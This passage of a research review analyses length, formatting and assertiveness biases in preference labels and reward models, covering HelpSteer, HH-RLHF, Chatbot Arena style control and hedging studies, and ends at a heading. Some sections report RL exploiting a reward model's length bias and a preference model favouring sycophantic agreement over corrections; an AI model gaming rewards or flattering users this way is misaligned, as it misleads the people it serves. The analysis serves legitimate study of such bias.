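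HelpSteer's prompts averaged 2,492 characters and often came with a document to summarise or search. HelpSteer2's prompts averaged 713 characters, and over 95% of them came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. These range from quick questions to long writing tasks, so the appropriate response length varies more among them than in HelpSteer.

We can't separate the effects of annotators, prompts and responses using the data in the two papers. Doing so would require rating a sample of the old responses under the new procedure. An easier check would compare the correlations before and after the improvements that NVIDIA and Scale AI made during the HelpSteer2 collection. Wang and colleagues report how agreement between annotators changed over these stages, but they give correlations only for the final data.

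### Across prompts and within pairs

The correlation between length and helpfulness across all responses can also be close to zero when the longer response to every prompt is rated more helpful.

| Prompt | Shorter response | Longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Quick question | 50 words, helpfulness 3 | 100 words, helpfulness 4 |
| Travel plan | 250 words, helpfulness 2 | 300 words, helpfulness 3 |
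| Essay | 450 words, helpfulness 3 | 500 words, helpfulness 4 |

The longer response in every pair is rated one point more helpful, so always picking the longer response matches 100% of the labels derived from these ratings. But across all six responses, the correlation between length and helpfulness is only 0.11.

The reason is that the covariance of length L and helpfulness H has two parts:

Cov(L, H) = Cov(prompt averages) + ¼ × average of (ΔL × ΔH)

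where ΔL and ΔH are the differences within a pair. In the example, the prompt averages have a covariance of zero and the pairs contribute ¼ × 50 × 1 = 12.5. To get the correlation, we divide 12.5 by the standard deviations of L and H across all responses, 165 words and 0.69 points. Most of the variation in length comes from the prompts, since essays are longer than quick answers, and it makes the correlation small without affecting a single comparison.

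Length can also correlate with helpfulness across responses without predicting which response in a pair is rated more helpful. If both answers to the quick question scored 2 and both essays scored 4, length and helpfulness would be almost perfectly correlated across those four responses, but the two responses in each pair would be tied.

The relevant figure depends on how the reward model is trained. A Bradley-Terry model learns only from differences between responses in a pair. Wang and colleagues trained their HelpSteer2 reward models to predict the ratings themselves, so those models could also learn from differences between prompts. The correlation of 0.0845 does not show how often the longer response would be labeled as preferred.

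### Longer and better-formatted responses in HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does report lengths for chosen and rejected responses. The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons of responses from 17 models. More than 6,400 people made the comparisons, with three to five judging each pair. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science (STEM) and coding prompts, and a company called Translated supplied those for prompts in 13 languages other than English.

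The last two columns below give estimates of p, the accuracy of the length heuristic. They are based on the means and standard deviations, using the same normal approximation as for HH-RLHF, with a correlation ρ of 0 or 0.5 between the two lengths in a pair.

| Subset | Chosen, characters | Rejected, characters | Length gap | p if ρ = 0 | p if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,803 | 1,659 | 8.7% | 53% | 54% |
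| STEM | 1,785 | 1,614 | 10.6% | 54% | 56% |
| Code | 2,285 | 1,914 | 19.4% | 59% | 62% |
| Multilingual | 1,130 | 1,091 | 3.6% | 51% | 51% |

In the three English subsets, the relative gap is larger than the 5% that Park and colleagues found in HH-RLHF, even though these annotators were better qualified and had far more detailed instructions. Under the guidelines, they were to slightly prefer the shorter response when two seemed tied, and otherwise to give length almost no direct weight. The gap may exist because longer responses were more complete. For code, the guidelines encouraged length, since annotators had to check whether the code contained enough comments.

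Chosen and rejected responses differ more in formatting than in length. In the general subset, chosen responses average 3.5 bold markers and rejected ones 2.3, a difference of 52%. List items differ by 14% (5.6 against 4.9), not much more than length does. Headings are nearly three times as frequent in chosen responses, but both averages are below 0.13 per response, so a few heavily structured answers may account for the difference. In the multilingual subset, where the length gap is smallest, bold markers differ by 77%.

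The guidelines tell annotators to prefer responses made more readable by suitable paragraphs, lists or tables, and to call a response "much better" if it has far better readability and formatting. A reward model that learns from these labels to score formatting highly has partly learned what NVIDIA asked for, so its preference for formatting is not all bias.

Annotators also explained each choice in one or two sentences. Wang and colleagues searched these explanations for keywords and found words related to verbosity in 31.2% of them, compared with 49.4% for correctness and 49.5% for coherence. The share for verbosity was highest for code (38.0%) and lowest for the multilingual subset (21.7%), which also had the shortest explanations. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where explanations were more than twice as long, the share was 46.5%. The keywords include "concise" and "shorter" as well as "detailed"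 and "thorough", so these percentages don't show how often annotators wanted more text or less. They do suggest that many annotators thought about length or detail, even though these are near the bottom of the guidelines' list of criteria.

### Length bias in reward models trained only on HelpSteer data

The 2025 paper also measured style bias in reward models trained from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct only on HelpSteer labels. It used RM-Bench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, each in a concise version, a longer version and a longer version with Markdown formatting. In the "easy" comparisons, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, while in the "hard" ones the incorrect answer is. A model unaffected by style would do equally well on both.

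| Training labels | Length gap in the labels | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% | 41.8 points |
| STEM only | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% | 20.5 points |
| General only | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% | 22.9 points |
| Multilingual only | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 6.5 points |

The subset with the largest length gap produced the most biased model, and the subset with the smallest gap produced the least biased, as expected if the bias came from the labels. But there are only four models, and the subsets differ in many ways besides length, including subject, language and annotators. The benchmark categories also combine length with formatting.

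A comparison that varies only length supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained one model on all three English subsets. It ranked the concise correct answer above a concise incorrect one in 84.6% of cases, but above a longer incorrect one in only 59.8%. The multilingual model's figure fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

A reward model's bias depends on more than its labels. A model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference from the same starting model scored 91.0% on easy comparisons and 64.5% on hard ones, a difference of 26.5 points. NVIDIA's 2024 reward model was trained on the preferences and helpfulness ratings for the same HelpSteer2 responses, but with a different starting model and training method. It scored 92.2% and 48.0%, a difference of 44.2 points.

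The team then used three of these reward models in reinforcement learning. On MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, the starting model's answers averaged 1,828 characters. Training raised the average to 6,920 with the English reward model and 2,310 with the 2024 reward model, but left it almost unchanged, at 1,830, with the multilingual one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the English reward model had learned from its labels to favor length, and that reinforcement learning exploited this until answers were far longer than anything in the training data.

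The 2024 reward model doesn't fit this explanation well. It had the largest difference between easy and hard comparisons, yet training with it lengthened answers by only 26%. The amount of training may be one reason. The run with the English reward model lasted 430 steps, though at a lower learning rate, compared with 100 for the 2024 model and 90 for the multilingual one. An earlier experiment, in the HelpSteer2 paper, produced no lengthening. Its reward combined predicted helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but not verbosity, and after at most 64 steps the average answer had gone from 1,514 to 1,497 characters.

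## Chatbot Arena: length, lists and bold text in users' votes

Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by popular vote, get no guidelines on length or formatting, whereas NVIDIA gave its HelpSteer3 annotators detailed ones. Arena users write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they like better. The chosen answers are on average 20% longer than the rejected ones, and more of them contain lists and bold text. This may be partly because the more popular models write longer and more heavily formatted answers. When the site's operators adjusted for which models were competing, length still predicted votes in 2024 and 2025, but lists and bold text added very little. Smaller arenas that copied the method give less consistent results for formatting.

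### How users vote

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) reproduces the site's rules. Users may ask anything and can continue the conversation until they identify a winner. Their vote doesn't count if a model's identity is revealed during the conversation. The site had collected more than 300,000 votes when the paper appeared, and LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, has released some of them as datasets.

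Arena voters write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, whereas an annotator working on someone else's prompt has to guess. But nothing makes voters read both answers to the end or check facts. The workers behind HH-RLHF also wrote their own prompts, but in the core of that dataset one model wrote both responses. In the Arena, the two responses come from different models, often of unequal strength. If stronger models also write longer answers, longer answers will win more often even if no voter cares about length.

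### Features of chosen and rejected answers

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared chosen and rejected answers in 49,865 pairs from an Arena dataset covering more than 70 models. Arena users supplied all the labels. In the table below, the first row gives the average length in words, and the other rows give the share of answers that contain each feature. The last column is calculated from these shares.

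| Feature | Chosen | Rejected | Relative difference | Lowest possible win rate in discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, words | 191.64 | 159.77 | 20% | – |
| Bold text | 7.61% | 4.54% | 68% | 63% |
| List | 38.84% | 31.67% | 23% | 55% |
| Emoji | 0.73% | 0.62% | 18% | 54% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.52% | 15.77% | 17% | 54% |
| Link | 1.20% | 1.08% | 11% | 53% |
| Affirmative opening | 7.30% | 6.45% | 13% | 53% |

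The 32-word length gap is, in relative terms, four times the 5% gap that Park and colleagues found in HH-RLHF. The averages alone don't show how often the longer answer won.

The shares don't give a win rate in discordant pairs either, because the 38.84% for lists also counts pairs in which the rejected answer had a list too. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the shares among chosen and rejected answers, and c for the unknown share of pairs in which both have the feature. The win rate is then

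w = ½ + (s⁺ − s⁻) / [2 × (s⁺ + s⁻ − 2c)]

The win rate is lowest when c is zero, meaning no pair has the feature on both sides. For lists, this gives 55%. If lists appeared independently in the two answers, c would be 12.3% and the win rate 58%. The win rate would be 62% with c at 20%, and 84% with c at 30%. The true figure is probably above 58%, because some prompts, such as a request for ten gift ideas, will draw a list from almost any model.

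When only one answer has bold text, that answer must win at least 63% of the time, which makes bold text a more reliable predictor of the winner than lists. But bold text is much rarer, so lists account for at least as much of the overall pattern in votes. Under the independence assumption, the label-level correlation is about 0.09 for bold text and 0.11 for lists.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 favours emojis and links and that humans do not, but the human figures are less clear. The relative difference for emojis is about the same as for exclamation marks, which the paper counts as a human preference. However, so few answers contain emojis that the difference comes to about 55 pairs out of nearly 50,000, and chance could produce a difference almost that large.

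The paper also finds that GPT-4's preferences are typically stronger than people's. This holds for its data from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that GPT-4 judges, where chosen answers are 36% longer than rejected ones. But in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled, chosen answers are only 13% longer, a smaller gap than in the Arena. The three datasets contain different prompts and models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. The paper has a better test of that effect, in which GPT-4 and several reward models compared answers with and without a given format.

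### Style control

In August 2024 LMSYS introduced an adjustment called style control to separate users' preference for a model from their preference for its style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method. The Arena already ranked models with a Bradley-Terry regression, in which every model m has a strength βₘ. Style control adds four terms that describe how the two answers differ:

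P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each γ measures how strongly users' votes follow one feature, and the regression estimates all the β and γ values together. For a feature f, the difference is

z = normalise[ (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B) ]

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. LMSYS points out that a difference of 20 tokens is small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but large between answers of 20 and 40. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the method and describes the second step as standardising over all battles (the Arena's word for comparisons). One unit of z is then one standard deviation of the relative difference.

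The formula suits length better than formatting. If one answer has bold text and the other has none, the relative difference is 1, whether the first answer has one bold phrase or fifty. A user who likes a few bold phrases but dislikes a page full of them would have little effect on the coefficient.

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
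|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Adding length to a regression that already includes formatting reduces the coefficient for lists by 72% and the one for bold text by 66%. Adding formatting to a regression that already includes length reduces the length coefficient by 7%. Most of the advantage of lists and bold text was therefore associated with longer answers. LMSYS calls length the dominant factor and the formatting effects second order.

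To see what 0.249 means in practice, take two models of equal strength whose answers have the same formatting. Model A writes 390 tokens and model B writes 210, so the relative difference is 180/600 = 0.3. LMSYS doesn't report the standard deviation of this measure. If it were also 0.3, z would be 1 and

P(A wins) = σ(0.249) = 56.2%

The probability of winning would be 59% with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 55% with 0.4. The relative difference can't exceed 1, so with a standard deviation of 0.3, even an extremely long answer would beat a one-word reply only about 70% of the time. By comparison, increasing the number of lists by one standard deviation raises the probability from 50% to 50.8%.

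A small advantage per vote can still change a ranking. On the usual rating scale, where 400 points represent odds of ten to one, a coefficient of 0.249 corresponds to 43 points. With all four features in the regression, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. How far a model moves depends on the length and formatting of its responses as well as on the coefficients. Controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus by only two places, while controlling for formatting alone raised it by eight, even though length has the larger coefficient. A likely reason is that Claude 3 Opus used less formatting than its competitors.

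### What a term for each model removes

Suppose model A always writes 400 words, model B always writes 200, and A wins 70% of their battles. Users may prefer A because it is better or because its answers are longer, and we can't tell which from these votes. In the regression, β_A − β_B can account for the whole advantage. The effect of length can be estimated only when the length difference varies from one battle to the next. If A wins 75% of the time when it writes 500 words and 65% when it writes 300, the length coefficient will be positive.

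The model terms therefore remove any link between length and votes that arises because models that are better overall write longer answers, or because users reward a model for consistently writing long answers. The remaining link comes from comparing each model's longer answers with its shorter ones.

Data from Compar:IA, a similar arena run by the French government, show how much the model terms can remove. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes, excluding ties. The table gives the change in the odds of winning when each feature increases by one standard deviation and the other measured features are held fixed.

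| Feature | Without model terms | With model terms |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +29.1% | +11.0% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +32.3% | +16.8% |
| Average sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% |

Controlling for who wrote the answer removes more than half of the link between bold text and winning in the regression, and almost all of the link between sentence length and winning. The large differences in the raw Arena shares may have shrunk for the same reason.

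The model terms don't account for differences in quality among a single model's answers. A model that understands a question well may write more about it and be right more often. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where the model explains its steps, which could make the answer both longer and better. A refusal is usually short and may lose because it doesn't help. A model may be especially good at coding and write long answers to coding questions. In each case, the estimated effect of length would include votes that users cast for another reason.

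The Bradley-Terry model's use of a single strength for each chatbot is also only an approximation. In 1.8 million Arena votes, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*) found that votes between versions of the same chatbot were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. They attribute this to users judging near-copies on the few details that differ. If those details include length or formatting, a single style coefficient for all pairs will understate their influence on votes between similar chatbots and overstate it for other pairs.

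Another way to reduce differences in quality is to look only at evenly matched models. Liu (2026) did this in *chatbot arena analysis*, a personal project without peer review, using votes from an Arena release of 140,000 battles. Using only eleven style features, the analysis ranked a random winning answer above a random losing one 65.6% of the time. Word count was the strongest predictor, but its coefficient fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other.

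Selecting close matches shrinks the length coefficient partly by construction, because a model's overall win rate already includes any votes it gained through length. Among models with equal win rates, the one that habitually writes more has no overall advantage left for word count to predict, even if users strongly favour long answers. The smaller coefficient therefore doesn't show that three quarters of the length effect was quality. Style control avoids this problem because it estimates model strength and the effect of length together.

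### Votes since 2024

The Arena published new coefficients in April 2025. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified. The table compares their results with the earlier ones and with those of RSI Arena, a much smaller 2026 project that used the same four features.

| Votes | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
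|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Chatbot Arena, April 2025 | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| RSI Arena, first round, 2026 | 0.169 | 0.294 | −0.007 | 0.223 |
| RSI Arena, second round, 2026 | 0.394 | 0.222 | 0.117 | −0.007 |

The coefficients in Chatbot Arena hardly changed over eight months, even though new models joined. They are expressed per standard deviation, so a typical relative difference in length mattered about as much as before. The effect of a fixed number of extra words may have changed if answers became longer or shorter.

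Emojis had almost no effect in 2025 (−0.004), which agrees with the small difference in the raw shares. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in the simple win rates, but their coefficients in the regression were 0.029 and −0.026 respectively, so much of that advantage probably came from the models involved or from other features of their answers.

The results for formatting were different in RSI Arena, for which Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model. Visitors to a language-modelling conference and people online then compared the assistants' answers. The ratings use 795 votes from the first round and 1,096 from the second, so the coefficients are imprecise. The 95% interval for length in the first round runs from −0.04 to 0.37, and bold text mattered in one round but not in the other. The evidence for an effect of lists is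 stronger, since in both rounds the interval lies entirely above Chatbot Arena's value of 0.031. These voters may have cared more about lists, or the assistants may have used lists mainly in their better answers.

The raw figures from RSI Arena also show how much the effect of length can be exaggerated without adjustment. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes with a clear winner. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and rose to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. But several of the weakest assistants gave very short answers, so these figures partly reflect differences in strength. With strength and formatting held fixed, one standard deviation of extra length raised the chance of winning only from 50% to 54%.

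Scale AI, which hired annotators for HelpSteer, runs an arena inside its chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) finds that an answer wins 20% of the time when it is 2,000 tokens shorter than its competitor and 67% when it is 2,000 tokens longer. If the side of the screen makes no difference, the other 13% are ties, and the longer answer wins 77% of the votes that aren't ties. These percentages don't account for which models wrote the answers, but Scale AI's regression does, and it still shows that users preferred longer and better-formatted answers. It also shows that they preferred answers that took longer to load, possibly because they took the wait as a sign of careful work.

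In the French votes, the length effect has the same direction as in the Arena's, but the features rank differently. With model terms and all other features included, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%, less than the 11.0% for bold text. Lists added only 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. Zilinskas and colleagues measured absolute differences, while LMSYS used relative ones, so their coefficients are not on the same scale, and this alone could change which feature ranks first. The French results give some support to LMSYS's choice, because one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among shorter answers but by 6.3% among longer ones.

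Bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when users voted after a single exchange, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. The effect of length fell from 10.9% to 7.7%, a drop small enough to be chance. People who continue a conversation may read more carefully, or they may be asking about different things.

Arena votes collected since spring 2026 are harder to compare with earlier ones. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that since 12 May 2026 the rankings have included votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site turned into battles. These battles tend to involve longer queries and harder prompts. Voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a regression term for each bias. A change in the length coefficient after that date could therefore come from the new mix of prompts rather than a change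 in users' taste.

### Bias or better answers

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes style control as a way to find out what users would prefer if every model had the same style. This is correct only if the style can change without changing the rest of the answer. Cutting an answer from 400 words to 200 usually removes information too, so the adjustment may also take away credit for useful content.

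Zilinskas and colleagues looked for evidence of this by comparing rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. Among 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation with the index was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all six other benchmarks too, though none of these decreases was statistically clear. If length and formatting only distorted the votes, adjusting for them should have raised the correlations. Benchmarks don't measure everything that makes an answer useful, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the view that the adjusted ranking is more accurate.

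In RSI Arena, each agent received the votes on its own assistant after the first round and had three days to improve it. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from a median of 61 tokens per answer to 508, and its rating with style control rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 points below. Style control already discounts extra length, so the longer answers probably contained something else that users wanted, although the length term may not fully capture how much users dislike very short replies. The assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra went from 519 tokens to 305 and remained level with the reference model.

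## Assertive and hedged answers in human judgments

The Arena's operators could adjust for length, lists and bold text because a program can count them. Assertiveness, or how certain an answer sounds, is harder to measure, and the evidence on it is less consistent. In one experiment, raters gave hedged answers lower scores and overlooked more errors in assertive ones. In existing preference labels, an authoritative tone helps predict which response raters chose, but responses that explicitly express certainty win no more often than plain ones. The penalty for hedging is clearer in reward models' scores than in the labels.

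### Measuring how certain an answer sounds

If someone asks how long cooked lentils keep in the fridge, an assertive answer might be, "Cooked lentils keep for five days in the fridge. Throw them out after that." A hedged answer might be, "I'm not certain, but cooked lentils probably keep for about five days in the fridge. It may depend on how quickly you cooled them."

Both answers give five days, but the hedged one has 24 words and the assertive one has 14, and only the hedged one mentions cooling. A rater who prefers one of them may be responding to its length or content instead of its tone.

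A word list is the easiest way to measure assertiveness. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) divides expressions into strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's", and weakeners, such as "maybe it's". In the study, 25 people saw trivia questions with only the beginning of a model's answer and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it 89% of the time after a strengthener, 86% after a plain statement such as "The answer is", and 10% after a weakener.

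A search for words of certainty will therefore miss many answers that readers take as confident, including the assertive one about lentils. Participants also responded differently to similar expressions, relying on "I'm pretty certain it's" 80% of the time but on "I'm pretty sure it's" only 52% of the time. "It is possible" is one of the most common weakeners in the study's sample of model answers, yet "it is possible to freeze lentils" expresses no doubt. Affirmative openings such as "Certainly!", which are slightly more common among chosen answers in the Arena, express willingness to help rather than confidence in the answer.

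A trained classifier can take context into account. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, had 14 coders score the assertiveness of 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and text from language models. The coders followed the same guidelines, but an individual's scores correlated with the average at only about 0.7. The team then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict the scores, and its error was less than half that of earlier methods. When trained on four sources and tested on the fifth, it did worst on arguments written by Meta's Llama 3. This is a concern for preference data, much of which is text from language models.

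To check the classifier against ordinary readers, the team asked 467 people in the United States to rate explanations that GPT models had written about political claims. Each explanation had an original, a less assertive and a more assertive version. The classifier's scores correlated with the readers' ratings at 0.59 across all versions. The correlation was 0.40 among the original explanations and 0.37 among the more assertive ones, but only 0.05 among the less assertive ones. Some decrease is normal within a group of similar texts, but the classifier seems almost unable to distinguish mild hedging from strong hedging.

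Imprecise measurement makes any link with preferences look weaker. If the classifier's errors have nothing to do with which response people prefer, then approximately

measured correlation = 0.59 × true correlation

Measurement error would reduce a label-level correlation of 0.20 with perceived assertiveness to 0.12. It would have little effect on correlations with length, because word counts contain almost no error.

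### Higher scores and fewer detected errors

The most direct evidence comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), in which people rated the assertiveness of model outputs. The researchers collected 1,500 outputs from five models: Cohere's Command 6B and Command 52B, MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 13B Chat. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions.

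The model received different style instructions, which the annotators couldn't see. For assertive outputs, it was instructed to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well. For hedged outputs, it was instructed to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. Two other instructions were to use simple language and to use complex language, and a baseline condition had no style instruction.

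The annotators were native English speakers from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. One group scored each output's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they considered important. A second group marked errors of seven types: factual errors, inconsistency with the prompt, self-contradiction, irrelevance, wrong formatting, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A third group rated assertiveness and complexity from 1 to 5.

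Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell which way the causation runs. Assertive responses may be better in general, or people may perceive good responses as more assertive. The second explanation is plausible because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one, whatever its tone.

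The instructions also changed the content of the answers, not just their tone. When Command 52B was instructed to sound uncertain about making sloe gin, its output disclaimed much knowledge of the drink and explained how to make regular gin instead. The share of refusals rose from 3.5% in the baseline condition to 24% under the uncertain instruction. A rater may give such outputs a low score because they don't answer the question, rather than because they sound uncertain.

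Hedged outputs got the lowest quality scores, while the assertive instruction raised scores only slightly above the baseline. This suggests that raters dislike hedging more than they like extra assertiveness, although the changes in content could explain part of the difference.

Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs for errors themselves and compared their results with those of the annotators, who were told to use Google or Wikipedia. The table shows the share of outputs with each type of error, excluding refusals.

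| Style instruction | Factual errors: annotators | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: annotators | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Annotators found the most factual errors in hedged outputs and the fewest in assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. Annotators marked factual errors about 57% as often as the researchers did in hedged outputs, 21% as often in baseline outputs and 9% as often in assertive outputs.

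The researchers' figures are based on about 60 outputs per instruction, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly eight outputs and could be due to chance. If the difference is real, one reason may be that hedged outputs were shorter and made fewer factual claims. Annotators reported so few of the errors in assertive outputs that chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers knew what the experiment was testing, which may have influenced their judgments.

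Annotators may have let their general impression of each output affect their judgment of its factual accuracy. An earlier experiment in the same paper supports this. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some outputs written by the models for a different prompt. The mismatch made these outputs irrelevant but didn't make their statements false, yet annotators marked more factual errors in them.

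A rater can therefore favour assertive responses without caring about tone. Someone who wants the more accurate response but notices fewer errors in the confident one will choose the confident one. A reward model trained on such choices could then learn to reward confidence.

Hosking and colleagues also looked at whether training affects assertiveness. At equal quality scores, Llama 2 was more assertive than the other models, while Command 52B was less assertive. Meta trained Llama 2 with RLHF, whereas Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. But the models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. Command 52B also had the highest average quality score of the five models, so a model can score well without sounding especially assertive.

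### Authoritative tone in HH-RLHF

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined existing labels for 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness, relevance and agreement with the user's beliefs. For one feature, it judged which response was more "authoritative and assertive".

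Each feature is +1 if the first response shows more of it, −1 if the second does and 0 if they are similar. A logistic regression predicts the crowdworker's choice from all the features. A single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by up to about 6 percentage points (going from 50% to 56% corresponds to a coefficient of 0.24). The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). The GPT-4 features therefore capture much of what a large model can learn from these labels.

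Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with parts of the data or individual features left out, and in some runs authoritativeness predicted choices better than agreement did. They plot the estimates for individual features with 95% credible intervals but do not list the numbers, so the 6-point maximum is the only effect size they state for the main regression.

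The estimates are probably somewhat too small. The regression starts from a prior that expects coefficients close to zero, with a scale b of 0.01. For a feature that differs in a share q of n pairs, this lowers a clearly positive coefficient by roughly

(1/b) / (n × q / 4)

With 15,000 pairs and q at 0.5, the reduction is 0.05, or about 1.3 percentage points. This assumes the features are unrelated.

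Other weaknesses could make the effect of authoritativeness look larger than it is. The regression includes conciseness and informativeness but not word count, and longer responses win more often in this part of HH-RLHF. Controlling for truthfulness also doesn't fully account for undetected errors, because GPT-4 judged which response was true, while the crowdworkers acted on what they believed. If an authoritative tone made false statements more believable to them, the regression would attribute the resulting choices to tone.

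The question also defined authoritative responses as confident, commanding or forceful ones that may lack nuance. Yet users may like both confidence and nuance. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports a regression of users' scores on features of the responses, in which reasoning and nuance predicted which response scored highest (coefficient 1.036, interval 0.888 to 1.185). The standard error of 0.090 implies that this is a 90% interval. In conversations where users chose the topic freely, the coefficient was 0.766 (0.549 to 0.992). This result counts against the idea that people simply prefer blunt answers, but it doesn't show that they like hedging, because a nuanced answer may explain its reasoning without sounding unsure.

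Human and automated judges may also differ. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* describes a feature that contrasts responses about concrete structures and measurable processes with responses that favour flexibility or "embracing uncertainty". With length held fixed, three language models preferred the concrete responses, while people leaned towards the others. The feature combines several ideas, but the result is still a reason not to treat language models' labels as evidence of what people think about uncertainty.

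*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) qualifies the earlier finding on agreement. It examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment with an automated grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so a preference for agreement does not always indicate a taste for flattery.

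Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train its Claude 2 assistant. The preference model's training data included some of the same HH-RLHF labels, along with harmlessness labels from an AI model. Given a user's misconception, the preference model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. The team tested agreement in both the labels and the preference model, but authoritativeness only in the labels.

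### Expressions of certainty and doubt in four datasets

*Relying on the Unreliable* covers both labels and a reward model trained on them. The reward model comes from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and its training data included HH-RLHF, OpenAI's WebGPT and summary comparisons, and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise. The study describes all the labels as human, but the last dataset's name suggests that at least part of it is synthetic.

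| Share of texts containing | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Weakeners | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Strengtheners and weakeners are both slightly less common in chosen texts. The study reports these differences as significant based on 95% bootstrap intervals, but doesn't give the intervals. In direct comparisons, plain texts were chosen 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. Texts with weakeners were chosen 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Plain texts won 54.5% of their comparisons with strengthened texts if "9% more often" is a difference in percentage points, or 52.2% if it is a ratio.

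These effects are small. If weakeners occur independently in the two responses, the shares in the table give a label-level correlation of about −0.02. The same calculation gave 0.11 for lists and 0.09 for bold text in the Arena. The effects are small partly because weakeners are rare. In about nine in ten pairs, either both responses contain one or neither does.

The study concludes that annotators are biased against uncertainty rather than toward certainty. This fits Hosking and colleagues' result that hedged outputs scored clearly lower than the baseline, while assertive ones scored only slightly higher. It is harder to reconcile with Sharma and colleagues' finding on authoritative tone, but they measured tone rather than strengtheners such as "I'm confident", and a response can have one without the other.

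Length probably doesn't explain the bias against weakeners. Longer responses have more room for weakeners and win more often in HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, so weakeners should be more common among chosen texts, but they are less common. A more serious problem is that some of the study's common weakeners, such as "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", often appear in responses that leave the question unanswered. Raters may have rejected those responses for being unhelpful.

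### The penalty for hedging in reward models

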